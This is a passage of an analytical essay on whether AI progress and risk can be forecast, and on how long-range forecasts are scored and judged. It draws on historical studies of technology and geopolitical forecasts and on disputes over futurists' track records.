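An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI could rest on past cases, theory or the forecaster's own judgement. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past cases in a reference class, meaning a set of similar drivers, but human extinction from AI resembles nothing on record. Theory can help when past cases are missing. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one happens from thousands of small impacts and some physics. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.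 That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster has a good record. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, after months of trying to persuade each other.

Forecasters' track records can't settle that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better, because the two differ only on rare events, which hardly affect the total score.

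The problem with rare events mostly doesn't apply to capability forecasts. If a forecaster keeps saying 50% when 20% would be right, the outcomes of a few dozen questions will show the error. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects are achievable, and that success in forecasting earlier AI milestones is evidence of skill in forecasting later ones.

AGI is a harder case. Most forecasters don't consider it a remote possibility, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecast of it has resolved, so nobody's accuracy on the question can be judged yet. A forecaster could also get different answers depending on whether they compared AGI with earlier AI milestones, with other technologies that researchers pursued for decades, or with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree and describe their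 objection as empirical. Their objection therefore supports wide uncertainty about AGI but doesn't rule out giving it a probability.

They also hold forecasts to a high standard because of how governments might use them. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company choosing research projects, or a ministry drawing up contingency plans, can act on weaker evidence. One reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to its claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which may be good politics but has no bearing on how predictable AI is.

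### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AGI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

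A forecast can also defeat its author's purpose. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of large language models, argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead. He says the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much money or official interest the companies would have attracted without the warnings, and they also had products that many people wanted.

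A forecast can still be accurate despite this kind of feedback. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p raises the chance to 30% + 0.2p because investors respond. A published forecast of 30% would be too low, since the chance would then be 36%. A forecast of 37.5% would be accurate, because 30% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 37.5%. The same calculation works when a forecast provokes resistance. If publishing p lowers the chance from 50% to 50% − 0.25p, the accurate forecast is 40%.

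There is always a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the response. There may be none if a government would ban large training runs as soon as the published probability passed some threshold. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows how strongly investors, rivals and governments will react.

Forecasters can deal with part of this problem by making conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if people respond in a certain way. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because officials can't learn from an overall probability what difference their decisions would make. An overall probability can also be misleading, as another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows with the example of an approaching asteroid. If everyone is certain that humanity would divert it, the chance of a deadly impact is close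 to zero, but people would still need to divert it.

Conditional forecasts can mislead too, because the condition may be a sign of how fast AI is progressing. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments restrict AI in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Suppose also that restrictions cut the chance of AGI by 2035 from 80% to 60% if progress is fast, and from 10% to 5% if it is slow. An accurate forecaster would then give AGI by 2035 a 52% chance if governments restrict AI and a 32% chance if they don't. Restrictions delay AGI in both cases, but a careless reader would conclude from these forecasts that they bring it closer. A question meant to measure the effect of a policy also has to specify how advanced AI is when governments decide.

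### A score, a method and a decade

The strength of these arguments depends on what is being forecast. They give little reason to doubt a forecast of next year's benchmark score, because the forecaster can learn from past scores and doesn't have to know which new technique will raise the next one. People still get such forecasts wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on two difficult benchmarks, and a follow-up for 2023 in which forecasters did so again. But people can learn to correct errors that repeatedly go in the same direction.

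The feedback problem affects what a benchmark score means more than whether anyone can predict it. Once a benchmark is famous, companies have reason to train for it. Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It had also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. A forecaster could predict such a score correctly and learn little about how well AI writes software.

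Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of the next major method, because anyone who could describe the method fully would already have invented it. Such a forecast would also affect what it predicts, since a laboratory could read it and start building the method.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six AI models could forecast scientific advances, using questions based on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. On advances from after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done. The multiple-choice questions were easier partly because someone who already knew the answer had included it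 among the options.

The models were also near chance at predicting whether a given advance would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. This is limited evidence against the claim that people can predict a success without knowing how it will come about, because many of the questions described the finding in detail. One described a particular kind of opioid drug that strengthens pain relief in mice without further affecting their breathing, which is much more specific than asking whether anyone will find a safer painkiller. GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance on advances published before its training data ended, so its failure can't be due only to the future being unknown.

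Predicting the decade in which AGI arrives falls between these cases, and how close it is to each depends on how much people still have to discover. If current methods are enough, forecasters can partly predict the date by extending trends in computing power and measured abilities. If AGI needs new ideas, they can at best estimate how often such ideas come. Suppose major new methods arrive at random, one every five years on average. The chance that enough of them arrive within ten years is then about 59% if AGI needs two more, and about 5% if it needs five more.

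Nobody can count the missing ideas without knowing roughly what they are, so Popper's argument does limit the forecast here. Experts disagree about whether any are missing. AI may also change how fast new methods arrive, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that reliable forecasts are especially hard when AI is improving AI. Government restrictions could delay AGI even if no more ideas were needed. A forecaster can still give a probability for each decade, but it will be much more useful if the forecaster also states the assumptions about missing ideas, how fast they will arrive and government policy, so that readers can change the ones they disagree with.

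## How a long-range forecast is judged

A forecaster who gives a probability for each decade may wait most of a career to learn how good those probabilities were. A fair judge then has to establish what the forecast meant, decide whether the event happened, score the forecast, and compare that score with a simple rule's score. The judge also has to ask why people are looking at this forecast rather than the many others.

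### Wording and resolution

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that specialists and others had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders, up to 25 years ahead. It judges the wording of a question by the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will India have nuclear weapons by 1993?" fails, because India had exploded a device in 1974 but had not declared itself a nuclear power. The researchers had instead asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence.

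Resolution means deciding whether the event happened, once the facts are known. Careful wording reduces disputes over resolution but doesn't end them, so Tetlock and colleagues scored some forecasts twice, once for each side of a dispute. When they counted the border between China and India as having changed, the 25-year border scores got slightly worse, but by about the same amount for specialists and non-specialists, so the dispute didn't affect the comparison between the two groups.

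### Accuracy, calibration and skill

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the event at 0.8 happens. The score is

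((0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.163

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecaster did better. But three questions are far too few to rule out luck. If the event given a probability of 0.6 had also happened, the score would have been 0.097.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% gives an expected score of 0.3, which is worse because lower scores are better.

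Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Good calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave where 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. Another forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and everyone else about 0.5%, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% won, a rate of 20%. The second forecast was still more useful, and its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

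Skill is accuracy compared with a baseline, a simple rule that takes little or no expertise to follow. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the formula

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

In the example with three events, skill against always saying 50% is 1 − 0.163/0.25, or about 35%. It is only 27% against always saying one in three, which is how often the events happened. The second baseline is demanding because nobody knew that frequency in advance. Tetlock and colleagues used a baseline of this kind and another that always predicted no change.

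A forecaster can be right most of the time and still do no better than the baseline, as Sergeant Finley of the US Army found in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts that 96.6% of Finley's 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" were right. Within two months, a critic pointed out that anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley did know something about tornadoes, which followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and only 23 of the 2,703 others. The percentage of correct forecasts was a bad measure of what he knew because tornadoes were so rare.

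Rare events also distort Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who gives 5% to every event in a set where 5% of them happen scores 0.0475 without being able to tell one event from another. A forecaster who does well on a set of toss-ups might score 0.15. Comparing the two scores would be a mistake, and an easy one to make when forecasters have answered different questions.

### What makes long horizons hard

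Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that checked large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned one himself. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he concludes that it is difficult to learn much from the forecasts, mostly because of how people made and recorded them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check, and it was wrong (the level was about 370).

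A precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. A commissioned study that tried to check this prediction found two sources of population figures, but neither covered 2000 exactly, and people disagree about where a city ends.

Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Words such as "likely" don't show how confident a forecaster was, because people use them for very different probabilities.

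Long-range forecasts usually have no baseline to be compared with. A forecaster can be right many times in a row by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. To find out whether a forecast was harder than that, a judge would want to know what a poll of educated people, or a straight line through the data, would have predicted at the time, but hardly anyone recorded this. Forecasters also seldom answered the same questions, so they are hard to compare with each other. Someone who predicts sports results will probably score better than someone who predicts rare disasters, even if the second person is the better forecaster.

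Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check their forecasts.

Recent AI forecasts avoid several of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gives probabilities for events defined in writing, and all its members answer the same questions. Even with these better records, people still have to wait for the outcomes, and they can still judge the results unfairly.

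### Friendly graders and famous examples

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made unusually many dated predictions, and graders have disagreed widely about them. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of 147 predictions he had made for 2009 were correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he assessed 108 predictions from a 1999 book and listed 89 as "entirely correct". But when Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions from that book, 42% of one group's ratings were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30% of another's. The volunteers couldn't decide in slightly more than 10% of cases.

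A forecaster's admirers can grade the forecasts as generously as the forecaster does. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% figure and cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. The blogger Dan Luu graded that list and found that 7% were correct. Luu and the volunteers graded different lists, so their figures aren't comparable, but 7% is far below 86%. Luu also traced the claim that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin to Fuller's statement that a future accounting system would treat wealth as energy. The supposed link is that people use energy to produce bitcoins.

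Grades also depend on how a judge divides up the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though he got the only surprising part wrong.

Independent graders help with all this, especially if someone writes down the criteria and the list of predictions before the results are in. They can't help if people only remember the most striking cases. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few brilliant predictions, and those who think it is hopeless list a few terrible ones. If a thousand people each make a prediction with a one in a hundred chance of coming true, about ten will be right and look prescient. Famous misses can mislead in the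 same way. Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists shows that an expert can be badly wrong about AI, but not how often experts are wrong.

### When one surprise decides everything

A long list of questions may provide much less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose the answers to 50 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 US election, and each candidate is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster gives each answer a 50% probability and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an expected score of 0.5. That is twice as bad, but the gambler ranks first half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

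A new training method can affect most benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who gets dozens of AI questions right may have correctly predicted only one development. Judges can partly correct for this by testing forecasters over several separate periods.

A forecaster's record can also look better because an unlikely event hasn't happened yet. In 1997, the specialists in Tetlock's study gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the non-specialists gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Had there been one by 2007, they would have scored worse on the nuclear-war questions, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Sempere makes a similar point about pandemics in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, people who say "about 0%" will usually have a better record than people who say 2%, until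 one happens.

For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event given probability p happens. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

### Forecasts that come due early

Judging date forecasts before all the events have happened can make even a perfect forecaster's dates look too late. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2020 might know that each of 100 milestones is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2021 to 2040, and so give a median of the end of 2030 for every one. By the end of 2025, about 25 would have arrived, all at least five years before the median. A judge who looked only at those 25 would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated progress,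 even though the forecaster expected a quarter of the milestones to arrive by then. The judge's sample leaves out the milestones that will arrive late, because they haven't happened yet.

Forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline can look too low if they are judged before all the deadlines have passed. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events, and even these forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 questions on Metaculus that had resolved by August 2024. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. It was in the data only because the Taliban captured the palace in 2021; otherwise the question would still have been open. Only 35 of the questions had,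 like this one, resolved early with a deadline after August 2024, yet including them raised the share of events that happened, compared with the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

The solution is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. This means waiting 30 years to judge a 30-year forecast. Lehmann's example is a 2008 set of earthquake forecasts for California that nobody can fully judge until 2038. A quicker solution is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that a judge can compare what they expected by now with what has happened.

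The AI survey's median forecast for solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. The error is striking, but people noticed it because the event came early, so it is weak evidence that the researchers' forecasts were too late in general. To test that, a judge would count how many of all the survey's milestones the researchers expected by 2026 and how many had arrived. Still, one early arrival is strong evidence against the forecast of anyone who had given it almost no chance of happening so soon.

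The same bias can reveal answers when researchers test AI models on old questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researchers could already know the answer only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, resolved early enough for a model to infer the answer this way.

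### Judging a scenario

A scenario is harder to judge, because its authors may not think it the most probable future, and even a best guess can be unlikely to come true on time. AI 2027 presented its story as a best guess, but its authors' median dates were later than the story's. If forecasters think there is a four in five chance that progress will be slower than in their story, a slower year is little evidence that they were wrong. Their beliefs about timing should be judged by any probability distributions they published alongside the story.

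A judge can also assess the story's claims separately. Some are about particular quantities at particular dates, such as a company's revenue, and a judge can check each one if the authors said how likely it was. Others are conditional forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala give the example that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can test that until someone builds such an AI, but a scenario may contain conditional claims that people can test sooner, such as how much faster AI improves when it speeds up research by a given amount.

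A scenario can also help people prepare even if it doesn't come true, but any bad story can be excused as only a scenario. Sempere worries that scenario planners can assume even more strongly than forecasters that they know the shape of events, and that they have no way to notice when all their ideas are wrong. Authors can reduce this risk by saying beforehand how likely they think the story is and what would make them abandon it.

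### Milestones, ranges and later panels

Forecasters can make some of the waiting useful by adding earlier milestones. Tetlock and colleagues asked for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, which gave them something to check long before the end. It also let them check whether the answers fitted together. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays steady, its chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most forecasters raised their probabilities less than this. (The risk needn't be steady, of course, and few people think it is for AGI.)

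A forecaster's accuracy on early milestones is only weak evidence of accuracy on later ones. Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades. A forecaster who learned the rule from short-range questions could apply it to long-range ones without noticing.

Ranges also give a judge more to check than single dates. Adamczewski recommends reporting AI researchers' answers on full automation as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of one median year. He would also show how much they disagree, since the middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. With such ranges for many events, a judge can check whether about 60% of the events happen within their ranges.

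The continuous ranked probability score can also grade a whole range of dates. It adds up the Brier scores for "will this have happened by then?" over every moment in time, so the result is in years. Suppose an event happens at the start of 2035. A forecaster who was certain it would happen at the start of 2040 scores 5, and one who spread the probability evenly from 2030 to 2050 scores about 2.9. If the event had happened at the start of 2040, they would have scored 0 and about 1.7. A judge can also score the years that have already passed without waiting for the event.

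When a question is important but vague, people can agree in advance on who will decide the answer. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question about whether, by the end of 2018, two groups would have "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction. The question named two people to settle it, and three physicists to vote if they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists is similar. The outcome of such a forecast depends partly on AI and partly on the judges, who may change their standards, lose interest or die. Judges also need clear instructions. In a study that Open Philanthropy describes, eight experts graded 100 old technology forecasts, and one of the five ratings they could give was "Not Yet", which is reasonable only if the forecast had no deadline.

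Another option is to ask forecasters about several definitions at once. Sempere mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". If AI meets three of them in 2032 and the other two in 2041, a judge can score a forecaster on all five dates without deciding which date counts as the arrival of AGI.

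## How accurate past long-range technology forecasts were

Researchers who checked several sets of old long-range forecasts found that between 14% and 76% of the technology forecasts came true, depending on the set. Most of this variation probably comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a success, so none of the figures means much without those details.

### The Year 2000

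In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. The book listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities grade the list independently. They rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

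The judges rated about 45% of the forecasts correct. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that they gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many applications of lasers, and their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing and communication technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and forecasters could see this trend.

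The judges graded all 100 forecasts, so nobody could improve the result by dropping awkward cases. But this meant grading items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", on which they disagreed widely. The study also had no baseline. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so it is hard to tell whether 45% is impressive.

Kahn and Wiener said that for each innovation on their first list, one could find a responsible person who thought it very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser noticed that the book also lists 25 less likely innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so everything on the first list should have been above 83%. Without the second list, their statement might only mean that they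 thought most of the innovations fairly likely. If they gave each innovation on the first list a 90% chance and 45% of them arrived, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

### Dated forecasts in official reports

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) grew out of a consultancy's analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If it happened in 1995, the forecast failed, just as it would have if the event had never happened.

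By this test, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Kott and Perconti (2018) report these figures in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They add that the study removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so its "long-term" result covers only 11 to 20 years.

Muehlhauser then commissioned the same consultancy to study forecasts of ten years or more, on technology and other subjects. The result was Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Open Philanthropy chose 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and RAND. The analysts dropped one because it only quoted other people's forecasts.

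They extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16 and judged 761 of them specific enough to check. They could establish what had happened for only 435, or 57%. The consultancy's own researchers checked the forecasts, and a senior analyst reviewed each result. Before the statistical tests, they removed 12 more forecasts as outliers because the dates were more than 23 years out. All 12 were failures, so removing them slightly raised the success rate.

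Of the 423 that remained, 152 succeeded, or 36%. Mullins compared this with the 21% success rate of a guesser who picks a random year in the next 36 for an event that could happen at any time in a 59-year period. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds both this baseline and the one in the 2013 study unconvincing. Mullins's baseline does look too easy to beat, because nearly a third of the verified forecasts were about population, and anyone could have done better on those by extending past trends than by picking a year at random.

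Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing. The numbers don't support this, because expert judgement succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test checked whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better than guessing.

The success rates for the other main methods were 49% for extending numerical trends, 42% for looser trend analysis, 38% for models and 31% for scenarios. These rates don't give a clear ranking, because the forecasts for each method came from only a few reports. Nearly all the expert forecasts were from one RAND report of 1964, and all the looser trend analysis was from one NASA report. Among the three reports that extended numerical trends, success ranged from 68% for a NASA report to 20% for one on agriculture, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods.

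The RAND report was also unusually hard to grade. It predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The analysts grading it assumed that they must have misunderstood the prediction.

*The Year 2000* was among the 16 reports, and 12 of its 32 verified forecasts (37.5%) succeeded. That is close to Albright's 45%, even though the two studies graded different selections from the book by different rules.

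### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti reported the most favourable result. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, each keeping to subjects they knew. A statement counted as true if, in any country, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. The graders could also give partial credit.

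The average score was 0.76. Technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, and those with mainly physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, scored 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that hit targets in direct view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and the 2013 study's 14% measure different things. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a predicted technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. They left out vague statements, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technologies, and anything too secret to check. When graders disagreed, the most knowledgeable ones had more influence on the final score.

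The list also contains opposite forecasts. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so one of them was going to be right whatever happened.

Some of the scoring rules made it harder for forecasts to count as correct. Kott and Perconti rewrote "possible, if research goes well" as a plain statement that the technology would be available, and they published two years before the forecasts' deadline. But they had no baseline for comparison, and it is unclear how many of the 81 statements an informed officer in 1995 would have thought very likely to come true. Kott was also chief scientist and Perconti director of the Army's research laboratory, which has to justify research that produces benefits decades later.

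One small study does allow a comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of some skill.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock and colleagues' study of world politics is the best designed of the group. Its forecasters gave probabilities, which the researchers compared with two baselines, one assuming no change and the other using the actual frequency of change. In 1988, 13 people judged which of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also judged 40 possible changes to national borders. The researchers left out countries like Iceland, for which "no"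 was too easy an answer.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists beat both baselines by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. They were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50%, 23% of the time compared with 45% for the others.

On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Both groups still did somewhat better than the baselines, scoring about 0.15 at 25 years. Nine of the 40 borders changed, so someone who gave every border a 22.5% chance of changing would have scored about 0.17.

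These results are good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but they are fragile. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and because the scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say that they asked easy questions about a calm period. The study also has little to do with predicting inventions, since the question was mostly which governments would build and test a weapon that others already had.

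### Two verdicts on futurists

Individual futurists are harder to grade than official reports, and two people who tried carefully came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky (2022) holds that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, and he responded to it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked a research group, Arb, to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three", before looking at how their predictions had turned out.

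Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left unclear cases out of his percentages, and the table shows how the percentages change if those cases count as wrong.

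| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Success rate without unclear cases | Success rate if unclear cases are wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rates Asimov's record as quite impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as poor. He concludes that these writers' guesses, though mostly casual, were accurate enough that people should take seriously AI forecasts made with more care.

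Dan Luu, the blogger who rated Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% rather than the claimed 86%, replied in September 2022. According to Linch (2022), who shared the post on a forum, Luu argues that futurists' overall record is quite bad and that this counts against present attempts at long-range prediction. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Among those with enough gradable predictions, Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% in the part of his book that Luu read.

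The two verdicts differ partly because they concern mostly different people, with Kurzweil the main overlap. Karnofsky relied on the volunteers' gradings of Kurzweil's 1999 book and counted "weakly true" answers as successes. By that measure, true and false answers were about even for the 2009 predictions, but for 2019 false answers outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% of the predictions were plainly false. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu thought any prediction that was less than true as written should count as false.

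Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether people can make surprising predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, while Luu asks whose methods a reader should trust. For Luu, it therefore matters whether the forecaster was right for the right reason. A simple count of successes gives Dixon full credit for correctly predicting that software would go on having bugs, even though he thought this would happen because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips.

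Neither has a proper baseline, and without one, a success rate can't show whether a forecaster did well. If informed people at the time would have given each prediction on a list a 5% chance, a futurist who gets 10% of them right has done twice as well as expected. But getting 45% right would be a poor result if they would have given each a 60% chance. Arb tried to deal with this by rating how far each prediction departed from what people believed when the author made it. This was sensible, but the graders were guessing at the opinions of 1964 more than half a century later, when they knew what had happened.

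Karnofsky's case supports his limited conclusion, because a forecast of something enormous deserves attention even if it has only an even chance of being right. His case doesn't justify trusting the dates or the confidence with which futurists usually give them, and he accepts that past forecasters were overconfident. Luu's results are a good reason to ignore the success rates futurists claim for themselves, but most of the people on Luu's list were popular writers with a few big ideas. The people Luu found more accurate knew their subjects in depth. However, Luu chose them from memory, which may have favoured those with memorable successes, and some of them were predicting only five or ten years ahead.

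### Horizon, method and field

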